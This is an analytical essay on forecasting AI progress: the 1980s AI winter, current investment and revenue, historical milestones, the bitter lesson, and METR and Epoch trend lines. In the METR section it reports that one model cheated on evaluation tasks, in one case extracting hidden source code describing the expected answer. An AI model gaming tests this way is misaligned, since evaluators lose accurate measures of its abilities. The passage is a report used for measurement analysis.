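*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where some researchers were uneasy that expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years, in which the vehicles would fail to drive, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought both this and a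 milder version were unlikely.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, described how a winter could happen. He said large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had barely studied the subject. When the groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and research money would dry up. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built XCON, doubted that the money would dry up. He argued that customers whose systems were useful but fell short of their hopes would learn what the technology could do and keep supporting it. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail while government funding held steady or grew. When an audience member asked which expert systems besides XCON had succeeded, McDermott named several but did not know how their owners were using them.

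Schank was closest to what happened, though the cost of upkeep mattered more than angry executives. Companies that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, because AI specialists were scarce and expensive. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and redirected its computing research towards high-performance machines. Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed, so disappointment was again not the only cause.

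The speakers in 1984 understood well how an AI boom could collapse, but most of them still predicted that it wouldn't. Drew McDermott gave a good description of the collapse but thought it was unlikely.

By most measures the slump was long. Haigh found that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Nobody won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI between 1995 and 2010. Haigh therefore describes a two-decade slump, whereas Wikipedia dates the winter from 1987 to 1993.

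The techniques behind today's systems still advanced during those years, often under other names. In 1984 an IBM program could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though each sentence took a mainframe all night. By the end of the 1990s a home computer could transcribe continuous speech. IBM did not call this work AI. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training neural networks with several layers, and small groups developed it, mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. Companies also kept using rule-based programs but called them "business logic". Deep Blue beat Kasparov two years before conference attendance reached its lowest point.

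The decline may also have been mainly American and British. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### How much one cycle can show

If Haigh is right about the 1970s, the field as a whole has gone through the cycle of boom and winter only once. It boomed in the early 1980s, collapsed at the end of the decade and revived in the 2010s with deep learning. One cycle is too few to tell how often booms end this way or how long they last.

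Machine translation fits the theory of boom and winter well, but it was only one application of AI. Its researchers made promises and then lost their funding, while ARPA kept funding other AI research at MIT and Stanford generously. In the late 1980s, IBM revived machine translation with statistical methods that learned from large collections of text. Similar failures have occurred during the present boom, while investment in AI as a whole kept growing. Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM) that IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, its quiz-playing system, and that Amazon lost tens of billions on its Alexa devices.

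Some booms do not end in a bust. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and became a commercial product at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups with university connections sold both. Databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, which sells them, is among the world's most successful businesses. Both technologies were hyped early on, so hype can't explain why only expert systems collapsed. Haigh argues that they collapsed because most customers could not build up the skills the systems required.

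### Testing the theory on the present boom

Haigh argues that early AI was vulnerable to funding cuts because a few laboratories did most of the work, needed very expensive computers, and had no product that could attract other sponsors. In 2026 a few companies again do most of the leading work, and their computers cost far more, but these companies have products that people pay for.

OpenAI and Anthropic have large and fast-growing revenues, although the figures are unaudited. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) reports Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at the end of July. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources. Less than seven weeks earlier, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August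 2026) put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion, so the two reports may not measure the same thing. Even with the lower figure, the two companies together would have about $105 billion, more than three times what they and xAI had at the end of 2025.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans. The $725 billion is five to seven times the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, depending on which OpenAI figure is right. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the four companies also build for search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, and a data centre earns money for years. But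 much of the spending can pay off only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

Adoption is rising more slowly than either. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured by the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

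That last figure gives some support to those who expect another winter. DEC's expert systems were supposed to save $40 million a year, whereas most firms in McKinsey's survey can't point to any effect on profit. But new technologies, such as electricity, are often slow to produce gains, so the figure doesn't show that AI's gains will never come. There could still be another winter if funders don't wait for them.

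In early 2025 Haigh thought that faith in AGI was driving investment in AI more than proven savings were. He noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in 2024 that he expected AGI within four or five years, which means by 2028 or 2029. If Haigh is right about what drives investment, investors could leave if AGI has not arrived by then, even if AI products are still useful. Haigh also doubted that language models could be the basis of real intelligence, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees that they will not lead to human-level AI.

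Part of Haigh's technical evidence is now out of date. He gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle about a car hidden behind one of three doors, and it gave the wrong advice every time. A few months after he published this, language models achieved gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad. Failure on altered puzzles is therefore no longer good evidence that language models won't lead to AGI, though the Olympiad results don't prove that they will.

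The case that commercial use has ended the cycle of boom and winter rests on who funds AI and how easy the products are to use. Haigh himself describes older AI as government-funded and rarely used outside the laboratory, and newer AI as investor-funded and widely used by the large technology companies. He adds that engineers packaged deep learning into services that programmers could use with only a vague idea of how the algorithms worked, which removed much of the skills problem that ruined expert systems. This ease of use also makes John McDermott's 1984 argument more convincing than it was then, because millions of customers can find out cheaply what a chatbot does for them.

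Paying customers protect AI companies from a change of policy at one government agency, but not from overbuilding. A company can have satisfied customers and still go bankrupt if it borrowed money expecting ten times as many.

### Losing money on a technology that works

Haigh expects investors to be disappointed "even if generative AI technology ultimately lives up to the hype", and he cites the history of American railways. Railways transformed the country, but in the second half of the nineteenth century European investors financed far more line than the traffic could support. In the 1880s J. P. Morgan bought up struggling companies cheaply and combined them.

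Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would be important, but they paid too much for shares. In March 2000 Cisco, which made networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company. By early 2025 it was no longer among the top fifty, although its sales and profits were higher than in 2000. Telecommunications companies also laid much more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002, and other companies later used the cable.

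These cases are good evidence that a technology can keep spreading after a financial crash, but weaker evidence that AI would keep improving after one. Railway track and buried cable remain useful for decades, but AI chips go out of date within years, so anyone who bought data centres cheaply after a crash would have less time to use them.

The methods also cost far more to develop now than during the last slump. Haigh recounts that in 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech-recognition system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Small groups could continue neural-network research because it needed so little money. Haigh reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and that developers expected to spend over $1 billion on each next-generation model. A crash that made such sums unavailable would slow the largest training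 runs much more than the winter of the 1990s slowed Hinton's work. Researchers could still look for cheaper methods, and companies could keep selling models they had already trained.

A prediction of another AI winter should therefore specify what will fall, by how much and for how long. For example, someone could predict that capital spending by the four largest builders will halve by 2030 and stay at that level for three years. A fall in Nvidia's share price would not show whether that prediction was right. Even if it came true, we still would not know how much later human-level AI would arrive.

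## What AI's own milestones did and did not foretell

Funding and conference attendance reflect how people felt about AI, but many forecasters prefer to look at what the machines achieved. They infer what must come next from milestones, which are publicly noted successes such as Deep Blue's. Six famous milestones since 1958 have a mixed record as predictors. Deep Blue and Watson led to much less than their publicity led people to expect, while AlexNet's influence was far greater than its contest score suggested. The perceptron took about half a century to fulfill its promise.

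### The perceptron

In 1958 the US Navy presented the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images into two categories. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results and answered "yes" if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer it changed the weights to make the same mistake less likely. According to The Conversation, the *New York Times* reported the Navy's claim that the perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence."

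A perceptron with one layer of weights cannot learn some simple distinctions. Suppose its inputs are the states of two lamps, and it should output "yes" when exactly one is lit. It computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x* is 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. With both lamps dark the total is 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. For one lit lamp to produce a "yes", each weight must be larger than *θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, the sum of the two weights is then also larger than *θ*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both lamps are lit. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved results of this kind in a 1969 book. Extra layers remove the limit, but no good way of training them was widely known until the 1980s.

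The Conversation blames the perceptron's perceived failure for an AI winter in 1974. Haigh's membership figures are evidence against a winter across the whole field, though work on neural networks did shrink. Today's networks are software descendants of the perceptron with many more layers, and they can see, talk and write, so part of the Navy's list came true about sixty years later.

### Deep Blue and Watson

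Also in 1958, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was a natural thought, because people who play chess well plan ahead, weigh risks and learn from mistakes, and they can use the same abilities to run a business or prove a theorem. A machine that played well would presumably have those abilities too.

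Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, in a match that *Newsweek* put on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Its special chips examined about 200 million positions a second, looking many turns ahead. It scored the positions with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he recalls that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed by the win. They had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy.

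They were right about Deep Blue itself. Its chips and formula were useless outside chess, and its way of searching failed even at the board game Go. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means considering 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. A chess program can also start to judge who is ahead by counting pieces, but Go has no such simple measure.

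The year 1997 was not unusual for chess programs either. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for jumps in the history of technology. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. The public noticed 1997 because that was when steadily improving programs passed the best human player.

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each with many programs, and pressed the buzzer if the best answer's confidence score was high enough. Ken Jennings, one of the losers, wrote that he and his fellow contestant were the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to "thinking" machines. IBM chose medicine as Watson's next field, and Haigh recounts that the company lost billions there.

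A quiz clue has one short answer, usually somewhere in the text that Watson searched, but a cancer patient's notes may be incomplete, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment. Like Simon, Jennings and IBM mistakenly took a machine's success at a task people find hard as evidence that it had the abilities people use for that task.

### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, programs had to name the objects in photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a network with eight layers of adjustable weights, which they trained on 1.2 million labelled images using two graphics chips made for video games. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

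Most researchers in computer vision soon dropped their own methods for deep learning, and the same approach spread to translation, Go and the prediction of protein structures. But Grace does not count AlexNet as a robust jump. It was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet contest, and that trend was very short because the contest had begun in 2010. AlexNet was a modest advance by this measure, but it was important because others could apply its method to other problems, which a graph of ImageNet scores could not show.

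### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton concluded from this success that "people should stop training radiologists now." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling. Gans now distinguishes between Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, and his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

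The prediction was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that CheXNet, released the next year, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most detect a single condition in one type of image, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, a Spanish radiologist says that AI performs close to the level of an ordinary radiologist on emergency images of the chest, bones and joints, but not close to that of a specialist.

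Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and there are still too few. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and now has more than 400, though the department has adopted over 250 AI models. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, also finds that radiologists are still in demand, but the shortage of 600 in the article's headline is of the technologists who take the images, and Hinton's advice was not about them.

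Even an AI that read images perfectly might not have reduced the need for radiologists. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had done all the interpretation, each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.64), so demand would have had to grow by 56% to keep them all busy. Growth of that size is possible. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, reading became faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. But one reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, which would make the 36% figure much too low for them.

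The law also protects the profession. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine because their job seemed especially exposed, and takes comfort that the profession has survived. That comfort is limited, because software developers do work that is just as digital and no rule requires a licensed person to approve it.

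Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had expected change too soon, but maintained that he was right about the direction. A milestone in image recognition was good evidence about that ability, but to forecast radiologists' employment he also needed to know what their work involves, who pays them and who is liable for their mistakes.

### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

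In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. One network, which had first learned to imitate strong human players, proposed promising moves. Another estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead. AlphaGo therefore avoided searching the 3.9 billion sequences that would have made Deep Blue's method impractical. DeepMind had said people thought a victory over a professional was at least ten years away, so many observers concluded that AI was ahead of schedule.

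AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without any human games, but it needed a separately trained network for each game. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that DeepMind had built a general way of making specialists. Sutton replied that DeepMind had simply not tried to build one agent for every game. Either way, the method needed a clear score, which most work outside games lacks.

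GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion adjustable weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of a text, but it could also translate, answer questions or write simple programs after seeing a few examples in the user's request. For ChatGPT, OpenAI further trained a later version on human ratings so that it answered requests helpfully.

Observers disagreed about what this meant. In 2023 a Microsoft paper called the performance of GPT-4, the next model, "strikingly close to human-level". An article in The Conversation countered that the old problems remained, since ChatGPT struggled with idioms and sarcasm. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that calling language models AI leads customers to expect abilities that the models lack. Both sides were judging the models of the day, but how quickly each model had overcome its predecessor's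 failures was more useful for forecasting. Within about two years of the Microsoft paper, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known rule drawn from this history comes from Sutton's essay, which argues that general methods that use more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers on a project lasting a few years treat the amount they have as fixed. The obvious way to improve a program is then to build in what people know about the problem. This is satisfying and works at first, but it later holds progress back because the additions make the program harder to scale up.

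Suppose the price of computation halves every two years. A clever piece of chess knowledge that doubles a program's efficiency then gives the same gain as waiting two years. After ten years, a rival using a simple, scalable method can buy 32 times as much computation for the same money.

Chess and Go are two of Sutton's four cases. He writes that Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge, and that this effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs combined search with learning on a large scale. His other two cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did far more calculation beat them, and deep learning later used even more calculation and less built-in knowledge. In vision, early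 researchers programmed computers to look for edges or simple solid shapes, whereas modern networks learn what to look for and keep only a few built-in assumptions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that these assumptions matter a great deal. Image networks like AlexNet are convolutional, which means that engineers build in the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that having a network learn this itself would multiply the cost many times. People also choose the network's design, collect the data and write the labels, so he called the claim that AI succeeds without human knowledge "sleight of hand". He proposed counting the total cost of a solution, including electricity and human ingenuity. He also warned that chips were improving more slowly and that only very large companies could afford the biggest networks.

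Later events support both men in part. In 2020 Google researchers found that networks with far fewer built-in assumptions than convolutional ones could match them when trained on enough images, as Sutton would expect. Brooks was right about the cost but wrong to think it would soon hold the field back. The largest companies paid it, and computation for AI grew much faster than cheaper chips alone would have allowed. Sutton's rule therefore depends on budgets as well as engineering.

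Language models do not fit the rule neatly. Patel told Sutton that people cite the essay to justify building bigger ones. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to run short of text and systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to outperform them. In his view, a language model has no real goal and does not learn from surprises during use.

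Patel thought developers could start with a language model and then train it by trial and error, as they did to reach gold-medal standard in mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves. He added that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up later, but in practice they became attached to it and lost out. AlphaGo's replacement by AlphaZero fits his view. The progress of coding agents since then fits Patel's, although software is more like mathematics than like running a business, because tests can show whether code works.

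The bitter lesson cannot settle this dispute. If language models keep improving, their supporters will say that computation has won again, and Sutton will say the same if systems that learn from experience replace them. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, thinks that Sutton's insight keeps proving right but asks what range of problems it applies to. Sutton himself told Patel that it is an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

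### Could anyone have used the rule in advance?

Sutton's rule compares methods, but a forecaster interpreting a new milestone needs a slightly different rule. A milestone is a better guide to future progress when its method is general and improves with scale. Anyone can make this rule fit six old cases by deciding afterwards which methods were general, so a fairer test is to ask what people could have known at the time.

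| Milestone | Had the method worked on other problems? | Did more computation or data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | Hardly | Not enough, with one layer |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Search had, but its chess formula could not | Yes, at chess |
| Watson (2011) | Not as a whole system | Unclear |
| AlexNet (2012) | Yes, on handwriting and speech | Yes |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes, on backgammon | Yes, given a clear score |
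| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes, one model did many language tasks | Yes |

AlexNet is the best example of the rule working. By 2012 neural networks had been reading cheques for well over a decade, and Hinton's students had matched Microsoft's speech recogniser in a few months. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote in their paper that they could expect better results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. A careful reader could have concluded that the method would spread. Using the same rule, that reader would not have expected much from Deep Blue, and probably not from Watson.

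GPT-3 is the only one of the six that came after Sutton's essay, so it comes closest to a real test. OpenAI's researchers had measured how their models improved with size and computation, and correctly bet that the trend would continue. But Sutton told Patel that he had not expected neural networks to be so effective at language, which had seemed different. So Sutton could not tell from his own rule where the next success would be.

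AI's past milestones are even less useful for predicting dates. Sutton regards AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players. Someone who recognized TD-Gammon's importance immediately would still have waited more than twenty years for AlphaGo.

The perceptron is an even harder case for the rule. After 1969 a sensible person applying the rule would have given up on the perceptron, because adding more inputs to a single layer did not remove its limits. Learning by adjusting connections eventually succeeded, but it needed a way to train several layers, far more data and chips that did not yet exist. Simon, Newell and Shaw's General Problem Solver kept its general strategy separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. Around 1960 it looked more general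 than the perceptron, which only sorted images, so a forecaster who had the right rule would reasonably have chosen it. But it proved a dead end, because it failed on realistic problems due to the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill later described.

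## Extending trend lines from AI's past

OpenAI's bet on GPT-3 relied on a series of measurements rather than a single success. Many forecasters now work the same way. They choose a measure of progress, a start date and a type of curve, then extend the curve beyond the last measurement. Extending the curve is just arithmetic, but the earlier choices are matters of judgement, so two careful people can make them differently and predict dates that are years apart.

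The usual choice of curve is an exponential with a fixed doubling time, as in Moore's prediction for chips:

value = starting value × 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

On a graph whose vertical axis rises in equal multiples, such as 1, 10 and 100, an exponential looks like a straight line.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI is the growth of time horizons. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled people to do most of them against the clock, and averages the successful times to get each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

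*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *β* controls how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is much shorter, a tenth of *h* if *β* is 0.6. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than a person at the tasks they can finish.

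Kwa and his colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. To forecast the best horizon a year later, someone could take the doubling time from any of three starting dates in METR's table:

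| Models counted from | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

For the last row, the sum is 320 × 2^(365/88.6), or about 5,560 minutes. (The original paper's rounded figure of seven months gives between 17 and 18 hours.)

Starting the trend line earlier makes it less sensitive to a few unusual models, but it then includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers trained very differently from today's agents. Starting later reflects current methods but leaves few models to fit. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and that range alone produces forecasts from 26 to 57 hours. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days over the same period.

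Opus 4.6 appeared about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. By then, the trends in the table implied a horizon of about 7 to 9 hours, but METR measured 12. When METR excluded the tasks that are publicly available online, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, so whether the model was ahead of every trend or close to the slowest depended on those tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the difference shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

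Anthropic's Mythos preview is stronger evidence against the slowest trend. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (May 2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which the slowest trend does not reach until about October 2026.

### When models outgrow the tasks

The January table also contains a mistake. In March METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had made the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If the figure for Opus 4.5 should be 20% lower, each forecast in the table also falls by 20%, which is small compared with the gap between 19 and 93 hours. Any given horizon would then arrive about one month later on the fastest trend and two months later on the slowest. The correction should also make the trend a little less steep, because it lowered the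 latest points most.

A shortage of long tasks is harder to correct. METR's set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 were longer than 8 hours, and METR had estimated rather than measured how long 26 of those would take humans. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, few tasks are close to the length at which it would fail half the time, so the estimate of that length depends on how the curve fits tasks of other lengths. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached the 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

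METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) encountered a different problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

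METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that take people far longer than those in earlier measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grew with task length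 would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out because METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

### The bend in 2024

The research group Epoch AI measures progress more broadly with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. New models can therefore be compared with old ones even after the easier tests have stopped being useful. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In a later analysis, with data to September 2026, it found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

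Both the continuity of the trend and the change in its slope matter to a forecaster. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Extending the new rate from there would have given a forecast of about 166 for September 2026, close to the 167 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored. Extending the old rate of about 8 points a year from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023 would have given only 153, even with excellent data and correct arithmetic.

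Time horizons also began growing faster at about the same time. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months, and at 15 points, every four months. But the two measures are not independent, because both weight programming heavily.

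Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024, which learned by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. This training works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so Epoch AI cautions that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the speedup, given as "90% faster", depends on how Epoch AI spaced the points on its index.

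### What keeps a trend going

In 1965, Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, which is the version now known as Moore's law. The revised trend held for decades, though no single technique lasted that long. When one way of shrinking transistors reached its limit, manufacturers usually had another ready, partly because the whole industry planned its research around the next doubling.

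A related trend, the rise in clock speeds, ended abruptly. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that when engineers shrink transistors and lower their voltage in proportion, more transistors fit on a chip and each can switch faster, yet the chip gives off no more heat. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, let clock speeds rise along with density for about thirty years. In the mid-2000s engineers found that they could not lower the voltage much further, because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. Someone who extended a two-year doubling from 3 gigahertz in 2004 would have predicted 96 gigahertz for 2014, but desktop chips that year ran at about 4. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The warning signs were in the physics of leakage, because the graph of past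 clock speeds did not yet show a slowdown.

AI's trend depends on growing supplies of computing power, money, data and electricity. The four largest builders of data centres planned to increase their capital spending by 77% in 2026. If they kept up that rate, their spending would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of the current annual output of the United States. Spending growth must therefore slow within a few years, unless AI makes the economy much larger. Electricity is also a constraint, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. If each year computing power tripled and chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity, demand for electricity would still more than double annually.

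Some growth comes from changes that developers can make only once. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% spends fifty times as much on reinforcement learning, even with a fixed budget. After that, its spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the budget.

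The trend may also speed up again if AI takes over more of the research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 investigating this. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR credited about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, but considered this figure very uncertain. METR also saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

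Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report before publication, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration on public measures came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Catching up fits the steady rise of Epoch's index, since a company can catch up without making the best available model improve any faster. But METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released, so a real acceleration might not yet appear in public scores.

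### Different curves through the same points

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* shows how much the choice of curve can matter. It forecasts when AI could do an AI researcher's work many times faster and more cheaply than a person. The model gives about equal weight to an exponential curve and to one on which each doubling of the 80% time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, with the model's central estimates, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. The next doubling takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. This infinite series of doubling times adds up to only 45 months (4.5/0.1), by which time the horizon is infinite.

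The table compares these two curves with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts at almost the same rate but flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling here is an arbitrary 10 hours.

| Months from start | S-shaped | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 84 minutes | 95 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 24 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
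| 36 | 9 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

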